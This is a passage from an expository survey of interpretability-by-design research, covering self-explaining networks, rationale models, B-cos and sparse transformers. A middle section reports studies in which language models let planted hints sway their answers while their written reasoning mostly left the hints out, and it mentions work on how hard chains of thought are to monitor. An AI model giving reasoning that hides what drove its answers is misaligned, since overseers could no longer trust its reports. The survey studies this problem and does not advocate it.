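To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed concepts by setting their weights to zero and checked whether larger weights went with larger drops in the predicted probability. A sum makes a good result likely, because removing a term lowers the total by exactly that term. The comparison of stability was more informative. Faint noise on a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet the heat maps from popular post-hoc methods changed considerably. For the self-explaining network, they searched near each input for the largest value of

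$$\frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|},$$

the change in the weights relative to the change in the concepts. It was consistently much lower than the corresponding figure for the other methods.

### Stable weights on unstable concepts

This measure can miss large changes in the concepts, because they make the ratio smaller. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, altered the pixels of a 9 so that its concept values moved close to those of a 2. The image still looked like a 9, and the network still classified it as one. Across the test set, an altered digit's concept values were typically closer to those of some digit from another class than a normal digit's are to those of the nearest digit in its own class.

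The weights barely changed under this attack, which surprised Zheng and colleagues. The network answered "9" when its concept values were close to those of a 2 but its weights were those of a 9. This suggests that the weights carried much of the evidence about which digit it was, although the explanation presents the weights only as the importance of the concepts.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked the first of the Duke prototype networks. Its weights are the same for every input, so it has a perfect stability score of zero. Yet after the attack, the closest prototype to an image of a 2 was a 0. They traced both failures to the lack of a constraint on $h$, the step from image to concepts.

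Later reimplementations reproduced the model's accuracy better than its explanations. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a replication with extensions, reached 98.9% accuracy on digits and 80.9% on COMPAS, but found that the model "rarely generates good explanations" and that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the original paper reported. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* attributes the poor explanations to the way the concepts are learned. Training them to reconstruct the input rewards them for storing any detail, including slant and line thickness, and nothing makes each concept vary separately from the others. A redesigned version had similar accuracy and smoother concepts, but was not clearly better at separating them.

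A readable sum is of little use in these conditions because the reader knows how much each concept contributes but not what the concept is. The same total can also be split in many ways. In the invented example, "diagonal stroke" and "flat top" contribute 2.7 + 1.6 = 4.3 to "7". One could replace these two concepts with the sum of their values, 1.7, and the difference, 0.1, and give the new concepts weights of 2.5 and 0.5. The total is still 4.3, but one concept now accounts for nearly all of it. Only the meaning of the concepts could favour one account over the other, and the formula contains no information about meaning.

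Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had named language as a natural next step, but a reviewer for the conference NeurIPS doubted at the time that the approach would extend to more complicated tasks. The approach is still used, for instance in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025), but a post on the forum LessWrong, *Self Explaining Neural Networks*, calls it the technique "no one seems to be talking about".

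### Choosing the words that count

Jaakkola had worked on a different design for text two years earlier. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale, and a predictor computes the answer from those words alone. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises the expected value of

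$$\|\tilde{y}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the predictor's error, the second counts the selected words, and the third counts the switches between selected and unselected words. In a ten-word sentence, picking words 3, 4 and 5 makes two switches, while picking words 1, 5 and 9 selects the same number of words but makes five switches, so the penalty favours phrases.

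Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews, whose writers had rated appearance, smell and other qualities separately. They trained the selector without labels showing which words were relevant. For appearance, 96.3% of the words it picked came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that highlighted words by attention weight.

This figure measures agreement with people, so it is evidence of plausibility. The case for faithfulness rested on the architecture, since the predictor can't use a word it never receives. But *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the selector, which reads the full text, can work out the answer itself and signal it through the words it selects. It might select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, so that the predictor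 only needs to detect the word's position. It could also select a comma for negative and a full stop for positive. In either case the rationale is short and the answers are right, but the selected text has nothing to do with the reasons for them.

As a remedy, they added a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words left over, and trained the selector to make it fail. If the selector sends a code, the real evidence stays among the leftover words and the third network finds it. They also tried a selector that first guesses the label from the full text, which improves accuracy but makes a code easier to use. On reviews of appearance alone, where guessing would be right about half the time, the results were:

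| Selector | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original, trained against the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Guesses the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Guesses first, trained against the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier that read the full text scored 87.1%. The third row looks very good in the middle column but very bad in the last, because the selector left nearly all the evidence in the words it didn't select. Training against the third network clearly reduced the problem, but the leftover words still predicted the label far better than chance, so the rationales remained incomplete.

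Jacovi and Goldberg, who had separated faithful from plausible explanations, took up these models in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that an explanation can be causally accurate and still mislead, because people assume that highlighted words are evidence. According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), they call the result "Trojan explanations" and propose an alternative in which the model first predicts from the full text, then a selector builds up a rationale until those words alone give the same answer. This removes the selector's control over the decision, but also the guarantee that the decision came only from the selected words.

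*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) makes the more general objection that a rationale model's architecture can't show that its rationales are explanations. A black-box classifier could decide on an answer and pick words to match, and a selector could learn to imitate the whole procedure. The finished model would look like any other rationale model, so people would also need to understand the selector to tell whether the rationales are explanations.

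Codes can also arise by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a selector picked a random 10% of each beer review, and a predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same selections, so they contained little sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had mostly memorised its training data. But during joint training, a selector receives feedback from this kind of predictor and may learn to favour whatever patterns the predictor relies on.

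Liu and colleagues then trained an attacking selector to find words in a negative review that the predictor would read as positive, and vice versa. The attack succeeded very often against the standard design, which is better evidence that the predictor relied on meaningless patterns. When they trained the predictor to be undecided about such words, the attack worked only about half the time. Agreement with human rationales improved by up to 9 points out of 100, from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance. The model's selector still often disagreed with people, nine years after the original design and on much the same reviews.

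### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to offer a similar explanation without a separate selector, because the network already computes how much it draws on each word. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in "Attention is not Explanation" (2019). In the text classifiers they studied, attention often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They also found very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

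For example, suppose two words each supply the value 2, and the network takes their weighted average. The result is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, but a heat map would highlight the first word in one case and the second in the other. In a real network, each position also holds information from neighbouring words, so nearly identical values are probably common.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation". They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights of a finished model one example at a time, without showing that training would produce such weights. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first. Attention may then count as an explanation for someone who wants a plausible account of a decision, but anyone who needs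 the actual cause has to test the particular model.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Highlighted words have to come from the input, and many reasons aren't stated there. *Rationalization* (2017) trained a network to write explanations of an AI agent's behaviour in ordinary sentences. It counted an explanation as correct if the sentence followed the same rule as the expected one. This score measured whether the sentence suited the situation and didn't take the agent's own computation into account.

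Large language models made written reasons common. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and reasoning models learn to do this at length. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, says that the technique turns opaque predictions into "interpretable rationales". Lei and colleagues used the same word, but their predictor saw only the rationale. A language model writing its answer can still draw on the whole prompt and on everything it has computed so far, so a lot of information can reach the answer without passing through the written steps. The steps can influence the answer, because the model reads its own text as it goes, but nothing in the architecture requires them to.

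One design restores a constraint by having the model translate a problem into symbolic steps, which a separate program carries out. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where such translation isn't feasible.

For ordinary chains of thought, researchers have to measure faithfulness. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a step is corrupted, it probably didn't need that step. Miles Turpin and colleagues, also in 2023, instead added features to the prompt that biased the answer, then checked whether the model mentioned them in its reasoning. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the two studies showed that chains of thought are often rationalisations after the fact.

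In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Another 2025 study, by James Chua and Owain Evans, was more encouraging. When a hint of this kind swayed DeepSeek R1, the model acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* notes that the study used one set of questions and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. R1's two scores, 39% and 59%, show how much the result depends on the hints.

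When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its text leaves out a cause, but the model may still have relied on the steps it did write down. The tests also cover only influences that researchers thought of planting. *Lie to Me* describes work on a separate property, monitorability. That work found that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they omit important factors, and that monitorability varied sharply between model families.

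*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its activations, using probes trained to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read all of it, and a probe applied afterwards did better. So the activations contained signs of the hint's influence that the text didn't make plain, and some of those signs were there before the reasoning started. This fits the idea that the model partly settles on an answer before writing its reasons, but a probe's success doesn't prove that the model used the information the probe detected.

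Chain-of-thought research took the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations from earlier work. Turpin's and Lanham's papers both cite Jacovi and Goldberg, and *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* refers to a "classical notion of faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg were themselves language researchers, so the distinction came from within the field. Rationale research had long mixed the two properties. As late as 2025, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* described rationale research as aiming at reasons that people can understand, while interpretability methods more often aimed at faithfulness. Chain-of-thought research did not take up the earlier attempt to guarantee faithfulness through the design of the model.

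### B-cos networks

Image researchers kept working on such a guarantee. *B-cos Networks* (2022) changes the basic operation of a neural network so that its whole calculation reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. Ordinary units usually add a constant, the bias, to their weighted sum. A B-cos unit has no bias. It scales its weights $w$ to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and for an input $x$ it computes

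$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top}x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point the same way. With $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears.

If $B$ is 2 and the input is (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5 × 1 = 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input and outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, where an ordinary unit would output 3. A unit's weights therefore have to point in nearly the same direction as the input to produce a high output. In tests on CIFAR-10, raising $B$ made the network's weights line up better with the images and made them easier to recognise as pictures of the object.

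For a given input, the second unit acts like a linear one with weights 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Each layer has such a set of weights, and multiplying them together gives one matrix for the entire network:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x.$$

This is the formula of the self-explaining network with the raw input in place of the concepts. Gao and colleagues therefore put the two designs in one family. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, notes that ordinary ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly. But their weights generally don't line up with the input in this way, and their biases leave a remainder that is hard to assign to any part of the input.

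The sum is exact, as it is in Steerling-8B, but it may not predict what happens when an input is removed. In the example, the unit with weights (1, 0) gives the second number a contribution of 0 × 4 = 0. If that number drops from 4 to 0, the input becomes (3, 0), the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second number was therefore lowering the output, despite its contribution of zero. B-cos networks lack the stability penalty of 2018, which targeted this kind of gap between stated weights and real effects.

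How much this matters in practice is a question for experiments. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two similar models. They removed every bias, replaced the linear operations with B-cos ones at $B = 1.5$, and trained the result to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech. Accuracy was within about one point of normal BERT on two of the tasks and 4.2 points lower on film reviews. They then hid the words that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell, averaged over different numbers of hidden words. A larger drop, in percentage points, suggests a more faithful explanation:

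| Task | Attention, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | B-cos sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 24.4 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Film reviews | 26.8 | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| Hate speech | 27.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The B-cos sum did best on every task. Part of its lead over ordinary BERT comes from the change of model, since post-hoc methods also scored higher on B-cos BERT for two of the three tasks. A model that relies on fewer words will lose more when those words are hidden. On the same model, the sum leads by 5 to 15 points. Attention was far behind the best post-hoc method throughout, which gives Jain and Wallace some support for this type of model. Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods, and agreed more with the B-cos explanations.

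Relying on fewer words can make a model depend more on shortcuts. In the hate-speech test set, 49% of the posts containing the word "black" were labelled positive. Ordinary BERT classified 53% of them as positive, the B-cos version 57%, and a version with $B$ increased to 2.5 classified 74% that way. Wang and colleagues argue that the explanations make such shortcuts easier to spot, but they leave removing them to later work.

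These papers tested only classifiers. A model that writes text would need a separate sum for every token it produces, and each sum would show how much the earlier words counted but not what the model inferred from them.

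## Can training make a network's own units readable?

A B-cos network's output can be broken down into contributions from its inputs, but this doesn't show what the units in between stand for. Researchers have also tried to make the units or connections themselves readable without sending the prediction through a list of named concepts. Some aligned a layer's axes with concepts they had chosen. Others forced most activations or weights to be zero, hoping each remaining one would have a clear role.

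### Turning the axes towards chosen concepts

The network dissection researchers found that a random rotation could remove most of a layer's readable units without changing the network's answers. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, looked for a rotation with the opposite effect. Their module replaces a standard normalisation step in an image network and transforms the activations $z$ as follows:

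$$z' = Q^{\top} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{\top} W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Subtracting the average $\mu$ centres the activations. The whitening matrix $W$, which depends on their covariance $\Sigma$, gives every axis the same spread and removes the correlations between axes. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the researchers can choose any rotation $Q$. They choose the one that gives pictures of each concept the highest possible average value on that concept's axis.

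Suppose a whitened layer has two axes, with the average picture of a bed at (0.6, 0.8) and the average picture of an aeroplane at (−0.8, 0.6). Rotating the layer to line these two vectors up with the axes moves the average bed to (1, 0) and the average aeroplane to (0, 1), so the first axis can be labelled "bed" and the second "aeroplane". The concept pictures can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images don't need the concept labels that a standard concept bottleneck requires.

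Chen, Bei and Rudin put their whitening module into four trained networks that recognise places, then trained each for one more pass over the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. They also divided the similarity of activations for pictures of different concepts by the similarity for pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. It was still 0.85 in a network trained with an extra term for classifying the concepts, so a layer can be trained to recognise concepts without separating them well.

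The axes' names were less accurate in early layers. When the researchers whitened the second layer, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The researchers reasonably treat this as a discovery about how the network builds up the concept, but anyone who trusted the axis's name would be misled.

The researchers aligned only three or seven axes at a time in these tests, and later layers could still use the remaining, unnamed axes. Mahinpei and colleagues later showed that an axis can carry extra information even after correlations are removed. Chen, Bei and Rudin themselves point out that whitening may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky".

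### Softmax linear units

Concept whitening needs examples of every concept, which is impractical for the huge range of things a language model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons more readable without choosing their meanings. They trained language models at Anthropic with a new activation function, called SoLU, in the MLP layers. The usual function acts on each neuron separately, whereas SoLU makes the neurons in a layer compete:

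$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

In each of these examples, the inputs to four neurons add up to 4:

| Inputs | Outputs | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0 | 1.76 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |

A signal passes through almost unchanged if it is concentrated in one neuron but loses three quarters of its strength if it is spread over four. Training therefore favors using one neuron per feature.

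Raters who didn't know which kind of model a neuron came from could quickly find a clear meaning for 30% to 40% of the neurons in ordinary models and 40% to 60% in SoLU models, depending on the models' size. SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, but adding a normalisation step after it restored their performance.

That step may have let the model keep some features spread across neurons. It subtracts the average of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns 0.88, 0.88, 0, 0 into 1, 1, −1, −1. Outputs a tenth as large give the same result. A weak pattern across many neurons can therefore regain its strength, as long as no single neuron is strongly active at the same time.

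Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* says in its summary that there is "no free lunch", because SoLU may make some features clearer by hiding others and making them even harder to interpret. *Interpretability isn't free*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a hint that the problem might be fundamentally unsolvable. At the very least, a larger share of readable neurons doesn't prove that the whole model has become more readable.

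### Why Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which many of the same researchers published three months later, showed why a network might resist having one neuron per feature. Its toy networks compress a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then try to recover the list:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

The pentagon network can perfectly recover any one of its five features from two dimensions if each feature is either 0 or 1 and only one is present. A negative bias $b$ cancels the interference of 0.31 on the neighbouring spokes, and slightly longer spokes make up for what the bias subtracts from the feature that is present.

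However, if two features that are not neighbours occur together, the network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. This error is bad but rare when features are sparse. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, 92% of inputs contain at most one feature. The network makes some errors on the other 8%, but it can store three more features than it has dimensions.

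The paper suggested three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the overlapping features in models that do, or combine the two. Anthropic's researchers tried the first but eventually judged it insufficient, for reasons they gave in *Towards monosemanticity* (2023). That paper made sparse autoencoders a leading method for studying language models.

They had even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. Features can't overlap in such a layer, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. A small example shows why. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The error is again the negative logarithm of the right token's probability:

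| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B, C or D, a third each | ¾ ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B, half each | C or D, half each | ln 2 = 0.69 |

The neuron that responds to two features is harder to interpret but predicts better, so training a language model to predict text will favour it even without superposition. This bias depends on the error measure. With squared error, both rows come to exactly 0.5. Anthropic's researchers noted that sparse autoencoders learn by minimising squared error, so they don't have the same built-in bias towards mixing features.

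The example shows that sparse activations alone don't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. But it depends on having too few neurons. With three neurons, only one of which can be on at a time, the model could use one each for A, B and C and leave all three off for D, which would reduce the error to zero. A real language model may always have more features than neurons, in which case some neurons would still mix features. Even then, the argument doesn't show how much mixing would remain in a much wider layer, and it doesn't cover limits on the connections between neurons.

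Sparse autoencoders also had the practical advantage that researchers could apply them to a finished model without making it worse at predicting text. In *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. They reported that these were better units of analysis than the neurons.

### Codes, word senses and small experts

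Some researchers kept changing the models themselves. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues gave each layer a fixed list of vectors, called codes. The model replaces its activations with the sum of the few codes that match them best, and later layers receive only that sum. If the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the model can use only one, an activation of (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0), which discards the 0.2.

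A codebook constrains a model much more strictly than an autoencoder fitted afterwards, because the autoencoder leaves the original activations in place, and whatever it fails to rebuild can still affect the model's output. Codes are also either on or off, so their strength can't carry extra information, as it did with soft concepts in concept bottlenecks. But a code can still have several meanings. Tamkin and colleagues trained models with up to 410 million parameters and found codes for things such as months of the year, which they could switch on to change the topic of a text. In their survey of design methods, Gao and colleagues note that how codebooks behave in larger models remains an open question.

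Backpack language models, introduced by John Hewitt and colleagues in 2023, give every word in the vocabulary several sense vectors. These vectors are the same wherever the word appears. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

$$o = \sum_j \sum_s \alpha_{js}(x)\, v_s(x_j).$$

Here $v_s(x_j)$ is sense $s$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{js}(x)$ is a nonnegative weight that depends on the whole text. The final weights turn $o$ into logits, so each sense contributes an exact amount to each logit. Changing a sense vector changes its contribution everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues traced some of the model's gender bias to one sense vector of words for jobs, and reduced the bias by weakening that sense throughout.

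The Backpack formula closely resembles that of the self-explaining networks of 2018, with word senses as the concepts. The senses are easier to study because they don't depend on the rest of the input, whereas the earlier networks computed their concepts anew for each input. But the weights still come from an ordinary transformer, so in a sentence about a river, a reader could see that the model gave a large weight to one sense of "bank" but not how it arrived at that weight. A Backpack model needed 170 million parameters to predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million.

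In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite Backpacks and concept bottlenecks as evidence that interpretability by design is still an active research area.

Monet, published by Jungwoo Park and colleagues in 2024, divides each MLP layer into 262,144 very small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two parts, one from each of two sets of 512. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts, but each layer stores only 1,024 parts.

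Park and colleagues reduced a model's knowledge of one subject by switching off the experts associated with it, with little effect on other subjects. This is good evidence that the experts specialise, but they are not fully separate. Every expert shares each of its parts with 511 others, so changing an expert's weights, instead of switching it off, could affect unrelated subjects.

### Weight-sparse transformers

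Codebooks and Monet limit which parts of a model are active, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI mainly limited the connections between parts in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A model with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many neurons, so they hoped each concept would be represented in one or two places.

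After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually reduces the share, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The models also limit activations, but less strictly, so that about a quarter can be nonzero at each point.

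The researchers then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that are enough to perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. The parts they could keep or remove, called nodes, were mostly single neurons, single channels inside attention, and places where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. For each node $i$ they learned a number $\tau_i$. If it is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data. The search minimises

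$$L_{\text{task}} + k \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\tau_i > 0],$$

which is the error on the task plus a penalty for every node it keeps. The usual target error was 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

At the same error, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

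The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark:

| Opening mark | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Double | positive | positive |
| Single | positive | negative |
| Other tokens | about zero | about zero |

When the string has to close, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type to the current position. The model writes a double quotation mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative. Each step is simple enough to check by hand, which is true of few explanations of language models.

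The researchers used a second circuit to predict an error on new inputs. To decide whether to close a nested list with two brackets or one, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose it writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. If a nested list has two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly writes two. If the list has 100 tokens, the average drops to 0.02 and the model would wrongly write only one. The researchers confirmed that long lists caused this error in the full model and in dense models of similar ability.

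The researchers chose three tasks to study closely because they looked simple, but reading these circuits still took about a day of work per task. More complex circuits also contained nodes with several roles.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose units that scattered weights require. Making a model sparser without making it larger also worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and had smaller circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They write that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

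They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate activations between them. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. In a post on the different kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls the need to train interpretable models "a downside of our approach", which the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao sees interpretable models as a way to study ordinary models, while Rudin had wanted to replace ordinary models with them.

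### Do the small circuits belong to the model?

A search that tries many combinations of nodes might find one that performs the task differently from the full model. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple stories and found evidence of this. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, held on two tasks about pronouns, but on a third, about question marks, it held for only two of the sparse models.

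Drori then made up a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can get the right answer by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Both rules work when the two people have different genders, as they always did in the examples Drori used for the search, but only the first works when they have the same gender. The full model was right for 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits were nearly always wrong on these sentences, which suggests that they did follow the second rule.

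Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. The post's method also differed from OpenAI's in that it usually set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects they were less faithful. OpenAI's successful predictions about long lists are still good evidence for that particular circuit, because they concern the full model's behaviour.

How researchers measure a circuit's size also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising each class then contained about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but removing weights from the whole network would reduce the number in almost any part of it. The circuits were slightly larger when counted in nodes, with 15.6% to 15.8% of all nodes in the main pruned models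 and 15.0% in the original network.

Zhang's result suggests that a reduction in connections can overstate how much simpler a computation has become. It doesn't refute the OpenAI result, because OpenAI's models were far sparser and learned under the constraint from the start. Drori also counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks.

Studying single weights avoids the search. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule, as a short computer program, for when the weight mattered. According to one rule, the weight mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

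To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, which should prevent most of the damage. They also did the reverse, which should prevent very little. A rule passed only if it met both conditions reliably on new text and applied to no more than half of the positions:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
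| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large and persisted whichever of four language models wrote the rules. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of weights in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the weights that are zero. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a rule, then 99.15% count as explained, and nearly all of those do nothing. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Because they can refer only to nearby tokens, the test would miss weights with a clear but more abstract role.

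### More neurons, fewer of them active

Anthropic's counterexample did not settle what happens in a layer with sparse activations and many more neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active passed on their values. Unlike SoLU, this rule sets all other activations to exactly zero, so no faint pattern remains in them.

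A language model described 100 of the neurons and then took the detection test, predicting each neuron's activity from its description:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |

The extra neurons alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many could be active. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the smaller dense one. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. These results are encouraging, but children's stories cover few topics in simple grammar, so the model may have come much closer to having enough neurons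 than a general language model could.

They also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense-layer neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, a rare direct view of superposition in a model trained on real text.

Because the sparse model's output at each layer is a sum of contributions from 8 known neurons, researchers can also use it to test sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic chose instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on a single layer's outputs, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They compared each neuron's output vector with the most similar feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, so even with these advantages, the autoencoder recovered the model's actual parts rather poorly. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

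Neurons in ordinary models may also be more useful than researchers assumed when they turned to autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that descriptions of a language model's computation are as sparse with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. But a description that uses few neurons can still be hard to read if those neurons are polysemantic.

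## Which tests of explanations survived the move to language models?

Many claims that a language model's neurons or features are readable are based on scores from another language model. A high score doesn't show whether the explanation would look different if the model being explained had learned nothing, or whether it helps anyone do anything. By 2018 researchers had tests for both, which they had tried mainly on image classifiers and simple models of tabular data. Language researchers have revived the first test, a comparison with untrained networks, almost unchanged, but tests of whether explanations help people are still uncommon.

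### Explaining a network with random weights

Researchers had many methods for drawing heat maps of the pixels behind an image network's answer, and they often judged the maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and redrew the heat map after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically, because randomizing the weights erases what it learned.

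Guided backpropagation, which traces a class's score back to the pixels and discards negative values at every ReLU, failed the test. Its maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which builds on this method, also failed. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score, passed. So did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from a late layer.

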